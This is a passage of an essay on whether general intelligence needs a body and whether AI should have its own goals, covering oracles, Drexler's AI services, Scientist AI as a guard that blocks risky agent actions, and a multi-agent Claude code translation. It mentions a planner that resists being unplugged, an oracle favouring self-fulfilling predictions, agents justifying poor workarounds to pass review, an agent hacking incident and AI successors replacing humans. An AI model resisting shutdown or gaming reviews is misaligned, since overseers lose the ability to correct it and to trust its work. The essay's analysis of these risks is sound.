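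Paolo and colleagues expect knowledge to pass mostly from language models to robots, with training on internet data giving robots a start before they learn by acting. They cite Ahn and colleagues (2024), who combined the two kinds of learning to control several robots in different settings. This fits Chalmers's point that a language model's representations are fairly easy to adapt for controlling a body. If general intelligence had to grow out of bodily experience, we might instead expect robots to acquire common sense first and pass it on to language models.

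Researchers could test whether a body helps a model plan or reason by letting one copy practise with a robot body while another studies written descriptions of the same events, then giving both copies problems that involve no movement. If the copy with the body did better, the case for embodiment would be much stronger. This comparison would be more informative than watching a robot fail in an unfamiliar kitchen. Such a failure doesn't show that intelligence requires a body, because the robot already has one and may have clumsy hands, react too slowly or misunderstand the task.

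### Which kind of body is necessary?

Physical hardware is necessary, but only because every program has to run on something. A pocket calculator has it too.

A general intelligence needs sensors and motors if "general" includes tasks such as kneading dough or carrying someone down a ladder, but it could borrow them for the job. Nobody has shown that it needs its own sensors and motors to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of subjects, although practising with a body may be the quickest way to learn how things feel and move.

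The case is strongest for requiring an environment that responds to the system's actions. Chalmers's arithmetical thinker could perhaps think without one, but it couldn't achieve any goals outside its own thoughts, so it would do very badly by Legg and Hutter's definition. A system also needs an environment to test its beliefs about cause and effect. Ma and Narayanan agree with Paolo and colleagues about this but disagree about whether to call it embodiment. The environment can be digital, and the system can learn a great deal from text before acting in it.

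There is little evidence that general intelligence requires a living body. Damasio's patients lacked signals that marked which options mattered, but a machine could have such signals without being alive. Jaeger may be right that only a system that maintains itself can set its own goals, but a system could solve a wide range of problems for people without setting its own goals.

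## What would a general intelligence without a body be for?

People would have obvious uses for a system that could solve a wide range of problems without setting its own goals, but it is harder to see why anyone would want one that did set its own goals. Bruiger asks why we should bother to build a superintelligence with a will of its own, since it might refuse to work for us. Without a will, he argues, it would be a tool, and we might as well build separate tools for separate jobs. He sees little advantage in making AI systems agents, apart from "irrational psychological reasons", including laziness.

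People employ others who have wills of their own. A plumber might rather be fishing, but she mends the boiler because she wants the money. A machine that needed nothing from us would have no such reason to help. Bruiger adds that we would have to negotiate with a machine that had its own purposes, as we already do with other people. He would prefer that we work on getting people to agree with one another.

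The other half of the dilemma, that the system would be only a tool, is less worrying. A tool that could cure diseases would still be worth having, and a general tool would be for whatever its users wanted. The important question is how much people would lose by building only systems that leave the choice of goals to them.

### Designs that leave the goals to people

The simplest design is an oracle like the one Armstrong imagined, which only answers questions. A farmer might ask it which crop will survive a dry summer and then decide for herself what to plant. She has the goal of a good harvest, and the system needs at most the goal of answering accurately. But it can't drive the tractor, and the farmer has to know what to ask.

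She also has to decide whether to believe the answer. Bruiger compares relying on a superintelligent oracle to elected officials' dependence on expert advice. He thinks rational trust requires roughly equal intelligence, because otherwise the officials have to take the advice on faith. This is too strict when an answer is easy to check. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that a finished one is correct, but there is no quick way to check advice about interest rates or a war.

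A system that only gives answers can still affect the world. If a trusted oracle predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. An oracle trained to make predictions that come true could learn to favour self-fulfilling ones. Developers could reduce the problem by scoring only predictions that nobody sees until after the event. But as Bruiger notes, nobody could use a system that was completely cut off.

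In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, a large collection of services for particular tasks, including developing new services, instead of one system that can do everything. A city that wanted a bridge could order traffic forecasts from one service, designs from another and safety checks from a third. Its engineers and council would choose between the designs. Each service would start when somebody needed it and stop when it had finished.

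According to Bruiger's summary, Drexler rejects the common assumption that advanced AI systems will be individuals that exist continuously, learn from their own experience, modify themselves and pursue goals in the outside world. He argues that such agents would have no compelling advantage over the collection of services. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options and let people decide.

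In this design, the goals come from whoever orders each task. The city can no longer simply tell a single system to sort out the traffic, and somebody has to make the services work together. Bruiger likes the approach but mentions the possible objection that services couldn't do everything an AGI could. He also asks how programming a collection that keeps improving its services would differ from programming an agent that keeps improving itself. One difference is that people could approve each new service before anyone used it. If they automated the approval too, it would be hard to say what difference remained, and Bruiger reads Drexler as warning against automating the process of automation.

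The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed another design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world without acting in it. One part would propose theories that could account for the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Scientist AI would treat people's statements as something to explain, whereas a language model trained to imitate people may simply repeat them. If a salesman says that a car has never been in an accident, one possible explanation is that the statement is true, and another is that he said it to sell the car.

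The system would take every plausible theory into account:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid x, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid D)$$

- $x$ is the question and $y$ is a possible answer.
- $D$ is the data.
- $\theta$ is a theory, and $P(\theta \mid D)$ is how probable the data make it.
- $P(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the probability of the answer if that theory is true.

Suppose a hospital asks how likely a new dose of a drug is to harm a patient. There is an 80% chance that the body clears the drug quickly, and then the risk of harm is 5%. There is a 20% chance that the drug builds up in the liver, and then the risk is 90%. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22, or 22%. A system that relied only on the more likely possibility would report 5%.

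Bengio and his colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to restrain AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a limit people have set. With a limit of 10%, it would stop an agent from giving the new dose.

The goals come from the people who ask the questions and set the limit. They give up having a system that can act for them, so somebody else has to carry out any experiments. Bengio and his colleagues published a research plan and have yet to produce a finished system. We do not yet know whether a system built this way could match one that also learns by acting.

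### How a coffee maker becomes an agent

Bruiger compares a voice-activated coffee maker with a household robot that can operate an ordinary coffee maker and many other devices. The robot is no better if all you want is coffee, but it can stand in for a person in other jobs. He then imagines adding functions to the coffee maker, so that it maintains its own supplies of beans, sugar, milk, water and electricity, and eventually controls a robot body that serves you coffee in bed. He asks where we should stop. The table divides his example into smaller steps.

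| What the machine does | What its owner still decides | Does it choose actions over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes coffee on command | when to have coffee, what to buy | no |
| Orders the usual beans when the jar is nearly empty | which beans, which shop | no, it follows a fixed rule |
| Plans all its purchases to keep costs down | how much to spend | yes |
| Also sends the coffee to the bedroom on a fixed track | how much to spend | only when shopping |
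| Runs the whole household with a robot body | what sort of household she wants | yes, in many kinds of task |

If an agent is something that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal, the coffee maker becomes one when it starts to plan its purchases, for example by ordering early when a dock strike is about to delay deliveries. The cart on its track gives it a moving part but doesn't make it more of an agent. So a machine can become an agent before it has anything that looks like a body.

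The planning coffee maker still has an assigned goal. Bruiger would say that it is neither a conventional tool nor a true agent, and that people who build such things want the advantages of both. In 2018 he compared the machine they want to a tame genie that returns to its bottle voluntarily. He thought the middle ground between a superior tool and a fully autonomous agent, if any exists, was probably narrow and unstable.

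He has reason to worry. Instrumental convergence implies that a good enough planner might resist being unplugged even if its only goal is to make coffee, because it can't make coffee when it's off. The AI agents in the hacking incident of July 2026 had assigned goals too. But his dilemma works only if we leave out agents with assigned goals, which may be what most people want. Such an agent can do far more than a simple tool, and it doesn't begin with needs that compete with its owner's.

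The owner can choose which decisions to keep for herself instead of finding one point at which to stop adding functions. She might let the machine spend up to £30 a month at three shops and require it to ask before doing anything else. Each restriction makes the machine safer but a little more annoying to use.

### Why tools turn into agents

People are tempted to remove such restrictions because agents save them work. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete AI systems that only inform people and leave every action to them.

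Part of his argument is economic. If a research project has 200 steps and a person needs three minutes to approve each one, she spends ten hours on approvals, and the project stops whenever she sleeps. If an agent plans the work, gathers the information and asks her to check only the final result, she might spend half an hour. In share trading, a firm that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't.

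Branwen also argues, more surprisingly, that agents will be better at learning and reasoning. A system can do better if it chooses which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. These choices are actions, and a program can learn to make them well through the same methods that teach it to choose moves in a game. A doctor who can order a blood test will usually make better diagnoses than an equally clever doctor who can only read the patient's file. If Branwen is right, taking away a system's ability to act would also make its answers worse.

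But choosing which page to read next is a very limited kind of agency. A diagnostic system could choose tests from an approved list and pursue nothing beyond the diagnosis. Branwen gives good reason to think that a capable question-answering system will contain some agency, but not that it needs goals in the wider world. Businesses also don't always choose the fastest arrangement. Many require a second signature on large payments, because one mistake could cost more than all the delays. Drexler's idea of letting people choose between options suits important, fairly rare decisions like these.

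Branwen's argument has held up well as a prediction of what developers would do. They can turn a question-answering system into an agent with a fairly simple program that prompts the system for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and repeats. Developers now use language models this way for long tasks.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents some common memory errors. Translating the 535,496 lines of code took 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

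Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical pieces of code, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. At the busiest times, about 64 copies worked at once. They then fixed errors until the new version passed Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks.

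The same model worked towards opposite goals in different roles. Sumner says the Claude that wrote the code "wants the code to get accepted", while the one that reviews it wants to find problems. The reviewers saw only the code changes and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They found real errors in code that looked plausible. We would expect this of a general system whose goals come from its assignments.

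Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and correcting the process. Early on, some agents used commands that interfered with the others' unfinished work, so he had Claude add a rule against those commands. The agents also began writing long comments to justify poor workarounds, and he told the reviewers to reject them. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. The team has fixed all 19 known faults that the new version introduced.

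Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in a good result. But the software developer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

The task suited agents unusually well. They could see from the old program what the new one had to do, and they could use the tests to check how much work remained. Ma and Narayanan's imaginary online agent, which has to find a way to make money, would have much less to guide it.

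### Hundreds of mathematical manuscripts

Mathematicians can also check a result without knowing how anyone found it, though this may take months. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a large collection of results from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model received about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. The average result took about three hours of computing with ChatGPT Pro.

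The model's goals were assigned in its prompt. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a line instructing the model to solve each problem completely, even if nobody had managed it before. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

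A computer has checked only some of the proofs. About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

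Some errors came to light immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Lean weakens Bruiger's point about trust, because a simple program can check the work of a far more capable one. But people still have to make sure the computer has checked the right thing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a problem with an earlier OpenAI paper about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof didn't match the argument in the paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably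 does solve the mathematical problem. In late October, OpenAI claimed a result about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the basis of modern physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists tried to establish whether it was correct.

Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the problems in OpenAI's October release itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. It also reports that OpenAI did not answer an enquiry about this. If the mathematicians are right, a system without a body or any stake in its own survival can both find good problems and solve them, which Bruiger treats as separate skills. But the model would have found the problems while carrying out an assignment, so finding them wouldn't show that it had a final goal of its own.

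Even a tool that does exactly what people ask could take away something they value. Mint points out that mathematicians develop new techniques and questions by struggling with hard problems. They might learn less from a correct proof if none of them had worked for it. Bruiger asks what machines are supposed to free us for if we end up automating everything.

### If it must have goals of its own

Suppose the necessity claim is true, so any general intelligence would have final goals that aren't ours. Bruiger thinks it would also need a living body, in which case a general intelligence without a body couldn't exist and the question of its purpose wouldn't arise. But if a system can get its own goals by reflecting on values, as Totschnig thinks, we can still ask why anyone should build one without a body. It might be a poor servant, but people might value it anyway, as they do many other things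 that don't serve them.

One use would be to learn about minds. Bruiger mentions that people pursue AGI partly to understand human thinking. Studying a mind with very different goals might show which features of our own minds are common to all intelligent beings and which come from our history. Biologists would like to study life from another planet for a similar reason.

However, people can build a mind without understanding it, as they already do with neural networks. Bruiger also warns that any model of a brain is something people have made and may not work like the original. You can't learn from an aeroplane how a bird flaps its wings. Researchers could study smaller systems first, with less risk. For knowledge about the rest of the world, they could use something like Scientist AI, if it works, without creating a being whose goals conflict with theirs.

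A second reason would be to have an independent party to deal with. A mind that had not grown up among humans might disagree with us usefully and notice mistakes that we all make. It might also trade with us. Economists point out that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she can spend the time operating.

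But the surgeon can't simply take the secretary's savings. Trade benefits the weaker side only if something protects its property, and Bruiger holds that, in practice, being more intelligent than someone means having more power over them than they have over you. Trade also might not earn us enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed.

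As for friendship, Bruiger asks whether we are so lonely on this crowded planet that we have to create new kinds of consciousness to talk to. We already have billions of people to talk to, and they often disagree with us. We don't need an independent mind to find our mistakes either. Sumner's reviewers found errors because he told them to. Reviewers that follow instructions would satisfy most people who wanted a second opinion, though not someone who wanted a friend with views of its own.

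Finally, we might want a successor. Bruiger describes transhumanists who think that artificial minds are the next stage of evolution and should replace us. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and machines might survive where we couldn't. Wanting a successor is perhaps the most natural reason to create something with its own goals. Parents know that their children will have their own goals, and we don't usually expect a child to serve a purpose.

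Bruiger mainly objects that such a successor might feel nothing. He thinks that feeling developed because living things are fragile and have to keep their bodies in balance. Robust machines that could survive almost anywhere might never develop it. They could spread through the universe without anyone there to enjoy it, and he doubts that this would fulfil any human hope, including the transhumanists'. His account of where feeling comes from is speculative, but nobody can guarantee that the machines would be conscious.

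Even a conscious successor might care about nothing that we care about. Children usually inherit some of their parents' interests and affections, whereas we have supposed that the machine's final goals aren't ours. Another question is who gets to decide whether to build a successor. Bruiger says there is no united "we" to make such a choice for the species. A couple can have a child without asking the neighbours, because the child won't replace the neighbours, but anyone who built a successor to humanity would be deciding for everybody else.
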